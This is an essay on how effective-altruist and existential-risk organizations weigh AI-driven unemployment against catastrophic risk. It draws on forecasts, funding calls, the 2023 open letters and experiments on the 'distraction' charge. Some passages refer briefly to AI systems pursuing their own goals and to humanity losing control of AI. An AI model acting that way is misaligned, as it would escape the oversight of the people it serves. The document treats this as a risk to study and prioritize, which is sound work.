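# How existential-risk organizations and effective altruists rank job loss against catastrophe

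## How effective altruists compare problems

People who want to limit harm from AI have to decide how to divide their effort between job loss and catastrophe, meaning a disaster on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Organizations that work on existential risk, and the effective altruists who fund and staff many of them, mostly consider unemployment caused by AI a real problem but less pressing than catastrophe.

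Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where time and money do the most good. Existential-risk organizations study or campaign against dangers that could cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. 80,000 Hours advises people on which careers do the most good. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, makes grants. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, researches AI risk and in 2023 published a one-sentence statement on extinction. The Future of Life Institute, also a nonprofit, campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies and that year published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause.

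### Three tests for an extra person or dollar

Effective altruists usually compare problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability. In the plain version, which appears in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a problem is large in scale if it affects many people, badly and for a long time. It is neglected if few people and little money go toward it, and solvable if more work would make real progress. A more exact version, in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, turns the tests into a product of three fractions (Coefficient Giving created the first version of the framework):

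good done per extra person or dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar)

The fractions stand for scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels everything except the good that one more person or dollar does. Neglectedness is higher in smaller fields because one new researcher raises the resources of a field of 100 by 1%, but those of a field of 100,000 by only 0.001%. It matters because of diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals find less to do.

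A low rank therefore doesn't mean that a problem is mild. 80,000 Hours notes that mass immunization of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it so vigorously that a new donor has less to add. 80,000 Hours also concedes that its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed its advice.

Unemployment looks crowded by this standard. The United States alone spends about $1.7 trillion a year on welfare, according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, whereas probably around 1,000 people in the world research how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend and how to keep control of them. But this compares a broad problem with a narrow one, and 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to rank higher simply because they are narrow. Very little of that $1.7 trillion goes to preparing for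 AI, so "job loss caused by AI", defined as narrowly as "control of AI", might also be neglected. Existing welfare systems would then count against its solvability instead, since a new person adds less where governments already do much of the useful work indirectly.

Some effective altruists also object to the method. The essay *Against neglectedness* distinguishes problems whose value is spread evenly over the work from those whose value is clustered, so that solving the last percentage point matters far more than solving an average one. The value of addressing job loss seems to be spread evenly, since supporting a tenth of displaced workers does roughly a tenth of the good. The value of preventing a catastrophe may be partly clustered, because half a safeguard may protect nobody. If so, a formula that gives every percentage point the same value will mislead someone deciding whether to join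 the work.

### What longtermism adds

The tests do not specify whose welfare counts toward scale. Many effective altruists hold some form of longtermism, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilization recovers, with one that kills everyone. Someone who counts only the present generation will find the second war about 1% worse, while someone who also counts future generations will find it far worse, since nobody is left to have descendants. With one generation per century and 100 million habitable years (figures that 80,000 Hours calls oversimplified), the second war would prevent a million future generations.

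Job loss normally belongs with the first war because it could ruin many lives, but people could still recover from it. The exception would be job loss that led to a permanent loss of human control.

80,000 Hours uses longtermist values to score a problem's scale, though its framework allows readers with other values to define scale differently. In its scoring table, a 0.01% reduction in extinction risk counts the same as an extra $1 trillion of world output a year. The organization describes such trade-offs as extremely uncertain.

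### A worked comparison

The following calculation illustrates how far the ranking holds if only people alive today count. All its figures are assumptions except the extinction forecasts.

Those forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have good records on mostly short-range political and economic questions. They forecast alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, so the figures leave out a future in which people survive but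 no longer hold power.

If 8 billion people have 40 years left each, they have 320 billion life-years in total. A 3% risk of losing them all is an expected loss of 9.6 billion life-years, and a 0.38% risk is an expected loss of 1.2 billion. If AI were certain to put one billion people out of work for five years, and each of those years were 20% worse than it would have been, the loss would be equivalent to 1 billion life-years (1 billion × 5 × 0.2).

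By the experts' estimate, extinction is nearly ten times as large a problem as job loss. By the superforecasters' estimate, the two are close, and modest changes to the assumptions can reverse their order. The job-loss figure would rise to 2 billion if people were out of work for ten years instead of five, and fall to half a billion if the chance of mass unemployment were 50%. With the other assumptions fixed, the two problems are equally large when the extinction risk is about 0.31%.

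Other results from the tournament fall on both sides of that line:

| Estimate reported by Hadshar | Chance of extinction by 2100 | Expected life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 9.6 billion |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1.2 billion |
| AI experts, top fifth at predicting others' forecasts | 0.24% | 0.8 billion |
| Superforecasters, top fifth at predicting others' forecasts | 0.088% | 0.3 billion |
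| AI experts, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 19.2 billion |
| Superforecasters, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3.2 billion |
| *For comparison: assumed job loss* | *certain* | *1 billion* |

Job loss comes out ahead in the "top fifth" rows, but these are based on five experts and sixteen superforecasters. People who are good at guessing what others will say may also not be good at predicting the end of the century.

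The rows about AGI, or artificial general intelligence, matter more for this comparison. The tournament's definition covered cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or a comparably profound transformation. A billion people are unlikely to lose their jobs to AI in a world without something of that kind. It is inconsistent, then, to take the mass unemployment as certain and to set it against an extinction forecast that includes all the futures in which AI disappoints. Put both on the same footing and even the superforecasters' figure is about three times the assumed job loss. (Job loss in such a world could also be larger or longer than the sum supposes.)

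However, counting only people alive today would shrink the extinction side of the comparison. Both groups placed most of the extinction risk after 2050, with the experts giving a 1.1% chance of extinction by that year and the superforecasters 0.03%. Many people alive today will have died by then, and those who remain will have fewer years to lose. Counting 40 lost years per person for a disaster in the 2080s therefore includes people who are not yet born.

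No one has shown whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument changed neither group's views much, even though both had incentives to share their best reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

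### Newer forecasts

These estimates all date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* predicts that both groups would now expect powerful AI sooner and would probably raise their estimates of the risk. Later surveys can only partly test this prediction, because their questions and respondents were different.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered. The question covered more than extinction and set no end date.

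The most recent figures come from a May and June 2026 survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. In 2022, AI experts put the chance of a disaster of that size at 12%, and superforecasters put it at 2.13%. The newer expert figures therefore do not show the rise that 80,000 Hours expected, although the comparison is rough because the panel changed.

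Killing a tenth of humanity would destroy 32 billion life-years, so a 10% chance of a catastrophe at least that deadly is an expected loss of at least 3.2 billion life-years, and a 2% chance is at least 0.6 billion. Job loss on the assumed scale would exceed the minimum expected loss from catastrophe only in the slow case, where AI remains an assistant to human workers and mass unemployment is least likely.

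In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a panel of experts, who put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment above 10% even with practical countermeasures. The survey counted losses above $100 billion as catastrophic, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). Two million people each losing a $50,000 salary for one year would reach that threshold. This is a much lower bar than a billion people out of work, so the finding can't be used as the probability of that outcome.

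### Tractability and who bears the loss

The sum compares the size of two losses, which is only the first of the three tests. A donor or job-seeker needs to know how much of each loss extra work would prevent. Suppose a given effort could either cut the experts' 3% extinction risk by one hundredth of itself, to 2.97%, or spare a tenth of the billion workers. The first would save 96 million expected life-years and the second 100 million, so extinction's tenfold lead in scale would disappear. Both fractions are invented, and nobody has good estimates to replace them. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest of the three tests to score. It also admits in its career guide that progress on AI risk is much harder to measure than progress on global health, and that people in the field disagree radically about what to do.

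Adding up life-years also leaves out how losses are distributed. Extinction would kill everyone, while job loss falls on some people and others may gain from the same technology. In the total, a heavy loss for one worker counts the same as many light ones spread over a population. A panelist in the study by Saeri and colleagues, quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, gave the example of 200 graphic designers who each lose a year's pay of $50,000. The panelist said they have suffered substantial harm "even if the rest of society is enjoying benefits." A person who gives extra weight to losses that fall on a few, or on people with little to begin with, could reasonably rank job loss higher than its total in life-years would place it. Better forecasts would not settle whether to give that extra weight, because it is a moral choice.

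### Whether the ranking depends on longtermism

Counting future generations increases only the expected loss from extinction. If one more generation of 8 billion people living 80 years each is included, the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast implies an expected loss of about 3.6 billion life-years, while the loss from five years of unemployment stays at 1 billion. With a million generations, the choice of forecast hardly affects the comparison. For a convinced longtermist, job loss can therefore rival extinction as a priority only through its solvability and neglectedness, or by causing lasting damage of its own.

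80,000 Hours says that even without concern for future generations or non-human animals, risks from AI and pandemics "would plausibly still be our top issues", provided that AGI is transformative and arrives as soon as 2030. It reasons that these risks threaten people alive today. Its career guide equates a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of a disaster that could kill everyone with saving about 80 million present lives. The guide also describes Neel Nanda, a mathematics undergraduate who was skeptical of longtermism but went into AI safety because of the danger to people now living. He later came to lead a research team at Google DeepMind.

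The arithmetic supports the claim for anyone who shares 80,000 Hours' view of the odds. The guide's author thinks the chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction is higher than 5%, and even 5% gives 16 billion life-years against 1 billion in the calculation above. The claim is much weaker for someone who accepts the superforecasters' unconditional estimate of 0.38%.

The condition about timing is also hard to meet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it comes this century, and gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039. The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. It expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. A model had already passed three hours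 by May 8, before the survey closed.

Someone who gave up both longtermism and the expectation of transformative AI would not necessarily rank job loss first. In that case, 80,000 Hours writes, factory farming and global health would rise, and for someone who also set aside animal welfare, global health might come first. They would have to weigh unemployment in rich countries against around 10 million deaths a year in poorer countries from illnesses that are very cheap to prevent or manage.

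## What 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy have written and funded

In February 2026, 80,000 Hours published Zershaaneh Qureshi's article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. Its case for working on catastrophe starts from AI taking over people's work:

1. AI could replace human labor in some of the most economically valuable fields.
2. This could transform society as deeply as farming and industry did.
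3. The change could be extremely fast, especially if AI speeds up AI research.
4. A fast transformation would bring major dangers, including existential risks.
5. People can make progress on those dangers, but few are trying.

Qureshi expects the first two steps to make readers think of mass unemployment. 80,000 Hours considers mass unemployment "a serious possibility" with severe consequences, but thinks that focusing on it means "missing an even bigger story." Qureshi argues that, until now, societies could advance only as fast as people came up with ideas and put them to use. AI that did this work might fit a century of progress into a decade. Governments would then have very little time to deal with AI systems that pursue their own goals, or with small groups that can seize power because they no longer depend on other people's labor.

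The low priority doesn't come from doubting that AI will take jobs. In a note, Qureshi discusses Maxwell Tabarrok's argument that people will stay employed even if AI outperforms them at everything, because AI will be used for the tasks where its lead is greatest, leaving the rest to people. Qureshi is unsure how strong the argument is. It requires AI labor to be scarce, but a company that can copy an AI worker cheaply may have enough copies to do the remaining tasks too.

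Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, writes in its 2026 career guide that the consequences of AI could be "much wilder" than job loss and "could arrive well before mass unemployment becomes a serious risk."

His reason is that AI companies could automate their own research first. Probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research today. If AI could do a mid-level engineer's job, the companies could run the equivalent of millions of engineers on existing chips. Each year, better algorithms have also more than tripled the number of copies that a given set of chips can run. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, estimates that automated research would most likely fit three years of progress into one. On those figures, 10 million digital workers would become about 270 million a year later (10 million × 3 × 3 × 3). They would also be smarter, and most people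 outside the industry might still be going to work as usual.

Qureshi begins with AI replacing human labor. Todd's process also requires this before it can start, but only in one field, so the two may disagree less about the order of events than they seem to. If all 10,000 frontier researchers lost their jobs, national unemployment figures would barely change.

This is a good reason to work on catastrophe first if AI research does speed up so sharply. Todd reports that experts give the argument for such an "intelligence explosion" a 40–60% chance of being broadly correct, and he allows that the process could take 10 to 20 years instead of one. In a slower transition, many people could lose their jobs well before AI became powerful enough to threaten everyone.

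### Where job loss appears on the problem list

In spring 2026, job loss was in neither of the two main groups on 80,000 Hours' list of problems. The seven core problems were loss of control of AI, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. The six "emerging priorities" were the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment, "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), AI-enhanced decision making, space governance and catastrophic AI misuse. Gradual disempowerment is the closest to job loss, since it involves AI replacing people in the economy, but the concern is more about people losing influence than losing wages.

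80,000 Hours may have left job loss off the list without having studied and rejected it. The organization revised the list in June 2025 to add AI-enabled power grabs and several emerging problems, and warned in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* that there were probably "many significant gaps and omissions." Readers also can't look up a current score for job loss. In a reply to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organization said it had moved away from numerical weightings because the rough calculations weren't really driving its views and gave a misleading impression of precision.

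In the career guide, Todd groups ordinary unemployment with homelessness and inner-city education as problems that people in rich countries naturally notice first, and argues that the same effort goes much further in poorer countries. The guide treats job loss from AI mainly as a problem for the reader, and includes a chapter on which skills will stay valuable.

### How much unemployment Todd expects

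In a May 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Qureshi asked Todd about mass unemployment, citing a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. Todd replied that "something like 10% unemployment could be quite likely", partly because AI improves so fast. If AI can do 0.5% of a job this year and that share grows eightfold annually, it will do 4% next year, 32% the year after, and practically everything in the fourth year, so employment figures would give little warning.

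Todd also thinks technologists are too quick to predict mass unemployment, because automating part of a job often raises wages and hiring in it. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analyzing images, so AI that speeds up this task makes them perhaps 20–30% more productive, and their employment has risen. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and teller employment rose for another 20 years. It fell once customers started banking on their phones.

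Whether workers in general end up like the tellers may depend on whether AI can do the last few tasks. Todd describes a model by the research group Epoch AI in which AI goes from doing 10% of tasks in 2026 to doing all of them by the early 2030s. Wages rise tenfold, keep rising for several years while the technology spreads, and then crash. If AI stops at 99% of tasks, wages in the model rise indefinitely, because everyone can work on the remaining 1%. Todd says he really doesn't know which outcome is more likely.

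He is more confident about living standards. He reasons that a secure job would help no one if AI caused an existential catastrophe, and that otherwise society will probably be 100 or 1,000 times richer and able to meet people's material needs. In that case, he thinks people would end up worse off than today only if inequality rose hugely and governments redistributed nothing.

This may be the best explanation of how someone can expect large job losses and still rank them low. But it addresses where people end up, not how they get through the transition. Someone who loses a job in the second year can't pay rent with wealth that arrives in the twentieth year. After a crash in wages, people without investments would also depend entirely on governments choosing to redistribute.

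### What the low rank rests on

Qureshi writes that there are "promising ideas for solving this problem", and names universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and wider ownership of AI capital. By the three tests, promising remedies are a reason to rank job loss higher, because they make it more solvable. Its low rank therefore has to come from scale, neglectedness or timing. Qureshi may have meant that others will carry out these ideas anyway, but that would be a claim about neglectedness and would need its own evidence. Governments would probably have to tax the owners of AI to pay for a large basic income, and the owners would have reason to resist.

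The evidence on neglectedness consists mostly of headcounts. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, which covers only organizations that explicitly brand themselves as working on "AI safety". 80,000 Hours itself estimates that "a few thousand" people work on the most important risks from AGI, and on its problem list it says only that the number is below 10,000. These figures partly reflect different definitions, but the differences matter because the problem is about nine times as neglected with 1,100 people working on it as with 10,000.

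Qureshi compares these numbers with the 3,000–4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. This supports the claim that fewer people work on AI risk than on the environment or health, but it doesn't show that fewer work on catastrophe from AI than on job loss from it. As with welfare spending, the broad subject of jobs seems to occupy more people than the narrow one of job loss from AI. Economists, labor ministries and unions all have some interest in AI and jobs, but most of them spend their time on other things.

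AI risk has also become much less neglected. When Open Philanthropy surveyed the field in 2015, Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants, and two of the main institutes had annual budgets of about $1 million each. A chart in the career guide from 80,000 Hours now puts spending on AI alignment and control at $1 billion. Todd acknowledges the change and suggests looking for stranger problems that few people have noticed yet. His examples include digital minds and gradual disempowerment, but not unemployment.

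### Open Philanthropy's reasons in 2016

Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was what the organization calls a shallow investigation, a brief look to decide what to research further. In one sentence, it listed "technological disemployment" and the legal and moral standing of AI agents among the concerns that Open Philanthropy had "not examined closely."

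A year later Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, announced in a post that AI risk would be a major priority. He saw at least a 10% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He had the impression that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, given that people would take precautions, but he thought the potential damage was so great that the risk could still justify a large bet on reducing it.

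Karnofsky also explained much more explicitly than Qureshi why job loss ranked lower. He recognized that automation could greatly worsen inequality and leave many people with poorer employment options. But he said Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely to focus on" such risks because they would probably develop gradually, leaving opportunities to respond, and because they were less extreme, less likely to become a global catastrophe, and somewhat less neglected. He added that this "could easily change" as the organization learned more.

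The second reason is still the stronger one, because people can usually recover from even very high unemployment. The first is harder to defend, because someone who accepts Todd's example, in which AI goes from doing 4% of a job to nearly all of it in two years, can't also rely on gradual change to keep job loss manageable. Karnofsky himself warned that rapid, unexpected progress would make all the risks harder to prepare for. Such progress would probably make catastrophe more likely too, so it doesn't by itself reverse the ranking, but it removes one reason to expect society to cope with job loss unaided.

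### Separate funding for jobs and catastrophe

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, handles job loss and catastrophe in different parts of the organization. Its Navigating Transformative AI fund is part of its work on global catastrophic risks, alongside biosecurity, according to the introduction to *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026).

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on January 25, 2026, invited work on subjects such as international agreements, testing AI models and drafting government policy. The organization typically preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. It ruled out governance work without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI, so a plan to retrain displaced drivers would not have qualified unless the applicant could connect it to those risks.

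In June 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a different call. The announcement, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, says the "vast majority" of the organization's work on health, science and economic growth isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI. The call might support, for example, technical help for emerging economies to withstand labor-market disruption. Arizona State University's notice to researchers, *Funding Opportunity* (2026), lists a planned budget of $10–30 million.

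Deena Mousa, a program officer at Coefficient Giving, explains why the call concentrates on poorer countries, though it is open to work on rich ones. Countries have often grown richer by attracting foreign factories and selling services abroad. AI could close off both routes by encouraging companies to bring production home and by automating remote work. A young population, usually an economic advantage, could become a burden as labor tax revenue shrinks, leaving less money for health and welfare systems.

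Mousa adds that explosive growth could make it technically possible to end global poverty quickly, but that nothing guarantees how the gains would be distributed. This is a serious problem for Todd's argument about living standards, because a basic income paid by the US government would not reach a call-center worker in Manila, even if the American companies that automated the job became very rich.

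The June call's full $30 million would be 3% of the $1 billion for AI safety in 80,000 Hours' chart, and the call covers other subjects besides labor markets, such as clinical trials and access to new medicines. The comparison is rough, because the $30 million is one round of grants from one funder and the $1 billion is for a whole field. But Mousa's particular interest in seeding new organizations and bringing in new people also suggests that few are already doing this work. Karnofsky's third reason, that job loss was less neglected, may therefore no longer hold for poorer countries.

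Mousa's team judges proposals by their expected effect on health and economic prosperity, and asks who benefits, by how much, at what cost and compared with what alternative. A project on job loss therefore probably competes for money more with malaria prevention than with research on controlling AI, so the two budgets are not a direct ranking of jobs against catastrophe.

### Other statements and individual views

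AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about AI risk, called technological unemployment "a real concern", but "not the kind of life-and-death risk for humanity that we focus on." This was in a set of answers from about 2024, which were posted on the forum LessWrong as *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*. The site argued that a superintelligence able to outcompete many people in the labor market might also be able to kill everyone, and that if humanity survived, people might soon live in an economy so productive that nobody had to work to subsist.

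Karnofsky makes a related argument in *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI*, on his blog Cold Takes. If AI replaced the more than 3 million truck drivers in the United States, he expects they would find other jobs, as workers have through centuries of automation. AI would put them out of work permanently only if it could do those other jobs too. AI that versatile might arrive close to when AI could threaten humanity.

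Neither argument covers heavy but temporary unemployment, which much less capable AI could cause. Karnofsky sees no reason to think this would differ importantly from the way jobs are destroyed and created every day. Todd's eightfold annual growth would make it different, because people need time to retrain and AI might learn their next job before they did.

Official texts and grants are a poor guide to what individual effective altruists believe about these risks. Coefficient Giving says in its governance call that its AI staff disagree with one another on many points. Personal donations can also be misleading, since many people who consider AI the most pressing cause donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, as Todd observed on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

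Some individual writers have been much less worried about job loss than the organizations, and others much more. *In praise of job destruction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports AI because it destroys jobs, as harvesting machines did, and worries only that it may not be good enough to destroy many. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, by the blogger jesswhittles, asks how people could keep power in a society where they don't have jobs. It proposes an alliance between those who worry about particular groups becoming marginalized, such as disabled people or people who struggle with technology, and those who worry about humanity as a whole losing power to machines.

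## The 2023 open letters and the charge of distraction

In spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety each gathered signatures for a public warning about AI. Critics replied that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms happening now. If they are right, organizations that rank job loss below catastrophe may also make it harder for others to deal with job loss.

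### How the two letters treated jobs

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on March 22, 2023, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. It gave some of its reasons as questions. One was "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The others concerned propaganda, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilization.

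Job loss was one of the stated reasons for a pause, but it figured much less in the proposed remedies. The institute wanted regulators, audits, liability rules and safety research. Last, it asked for "well-resourced institutions for coping with" economic and political disruption, but didn't say what these would do for someone out of work. The pause would have protected few jobs, because companies could have kept selling and using the systems they already had.

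Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute denied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was unconcerned about present harms. It listed "adverse impact on labor" among them and called present and future dangers "not mutually exclusive challenges." It also named initiatives it had supported, including the EU's AI Act, US action against misleading claims about AI, and arms control for autonomous weapons, none of which is mainly about employment.

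The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on May 30, is a single sentence. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention work. The center explained in a preamble that people were already discussing a "broad spectrum" of risks from AI but found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones.

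The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address harms people were already feeling. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, gave malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as examples of immediate risks, but didn't mention jobs. The statement itself also left out jobs, but the omission is more telling here because Hendrycks was listing present problems.

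### What a signature shows

According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 people signed the extinction statement. They agreed that extinction from AI belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, but a person could believe that and still consider job loss more urgent. The signatories include Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist known for his research on technology and work, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Their signatures are weak evidence that either man ranked extinction above his own subject.

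Signatures on the pause letter are even harder to interpret because it covered so many issues. The Future of Life Institute says its staff wrote the letter with advice from AI experts and heads of nonprofits, that other signatories first saw it when asked to sign, and that not all of them fully agreed with it.

For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories about their motives. In a summary for Communications of the ACM, they report that all the interviewees thought companies were developing and deploying advanced AI dangerously fast. But many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and existential risk wasn't their main concern. The number of signatures therefore overstates how many people shared the organizers' priorities.

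The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and went on building more powerful systems. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a 2023 reply to the statement, argued that if these executives believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers at once. Their decision to keep building is reasonable evidence that they didn't think the danger was imminent, but only weak evidence that they doubted it was real, because they might have expected it to come later or feared that a company that stopped alone would fall behind.

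### Jobs in later statements

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the Future of Life Institute launched another appeal on October 22, 2025. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it.

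The preamble to the statement lists concerns ranging from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" to "potential human extinction." The statement itself mentions neither. People who fear for their jobs and people who fear for the species can therefore both sign it without agreeing on which fear should come first.

Jobs are more prominent in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition including the Future of Life Institute issued in March. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and "then in most jobs and decision-making roles", with power passing to unaccountable institutions and their machines. Its principles include a ban on superintelligence, broadly shared prosperity, and democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work. The declaration therefore raises job loss alongside loss of control, although it doesn't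 mention extinction by name.

The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, was blunter. The press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), quotes him as saying that AI companies are "poised to wreak havoc on the economy by eliminating jobs" and concentrating power in the hands of a few billionaires.

The Center for AI Safety has also paid more attention to jobs, at least in its newsletter. A 2026 issue covered layoffs at Amazon, Meta, Atlassian and Block alongside automated warfare and the Pro-Human declaration. The issue said more than 20% of software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area could plausibly lose their jobs that year, but noted the objection that companies exaggerate AI's role in layoffs to appeal to investors.

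### The case against talking about extinction

The pause letter's first reference was to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected to the letter within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered discussion toward imagined "powerful digital minds."

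Their objection was partly about responsibility. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems." It calls on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. A union or a court can challenge a company's decision to replace its staff with software. People who see AI as an independent force that threatens everyone may be less likely to ask who made that decision and who profited.

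In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter promoted priorities that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that portraying AI as all-powerful encourages countries to race for it, attracts investment, weakens the case for regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

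A company can use talk of extinction to make its products sound powerful, but it can also dismiss such talk to avoid regulation. No leader from Meta had signed the extinction statement when the Center for AI Safety announced it. In November 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the distraction charge too, warning that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges.

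Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction may mean that it reduces public concern about present harms, diverts money and talent, or takes up lawmakers' time. These claims need different evidence, and one could be true even if the others are false.

### Public concern

The claim about public concern appears in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a report on a paper by academic ethicists. The ethicists argue that people who predict distant disasters, and reporters who ask for such predictions, do the public a disservice.

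*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim, with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups.

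Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, or how large its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions. Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If this increase came at the expense of concern about immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

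| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of reading about existential threats | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
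| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. The adjusted values account for the number of hypotheses tested.

The 0.42-point drop in perceived impact is the experiments' best evidence for the distraction charge, but it narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Most of the increases could also be due to chance, so the experiments don't show that warnings about extinction make people more worried about present harms either.

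Hoes and Gilardi report that job losses were among participants' most pressing concerns, along with bias, misinformation and other ethical problems, even after participants had read about existential threats. But the table shows effects only for immediate harms as a group, so concern about jobs could have fallen slightly while concern about bias rose.

Ratings are also an imperfect test of distraction, because a person can give every danger a nine out of ten. The charge is about which danger people attend to when they can't attend to all of them. The researchers collected rankings in the first two experiments but used the ratings to evaluate the charge. Reading a few headlines in one sitting may also affect people differently from months of news coverage.

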